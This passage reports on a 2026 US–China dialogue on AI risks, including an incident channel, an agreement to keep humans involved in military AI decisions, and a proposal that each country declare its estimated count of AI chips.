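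In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. They also announce a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The quoted passages mention no declarations, inspections or limits on chips. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

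On November 11, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent later said they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

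A chip count could not verify that promise, because it would not show whether a human had approved an attack. The two governments could still use the dialogue to start work on a count without inspections. Each could tell the other how many AI chips it believed were in its territory and how it had arrived at the figure, and the other could compare this with its own estimates. Even that would be a large step for China, which would have to reveal how well the American export controls had worked.
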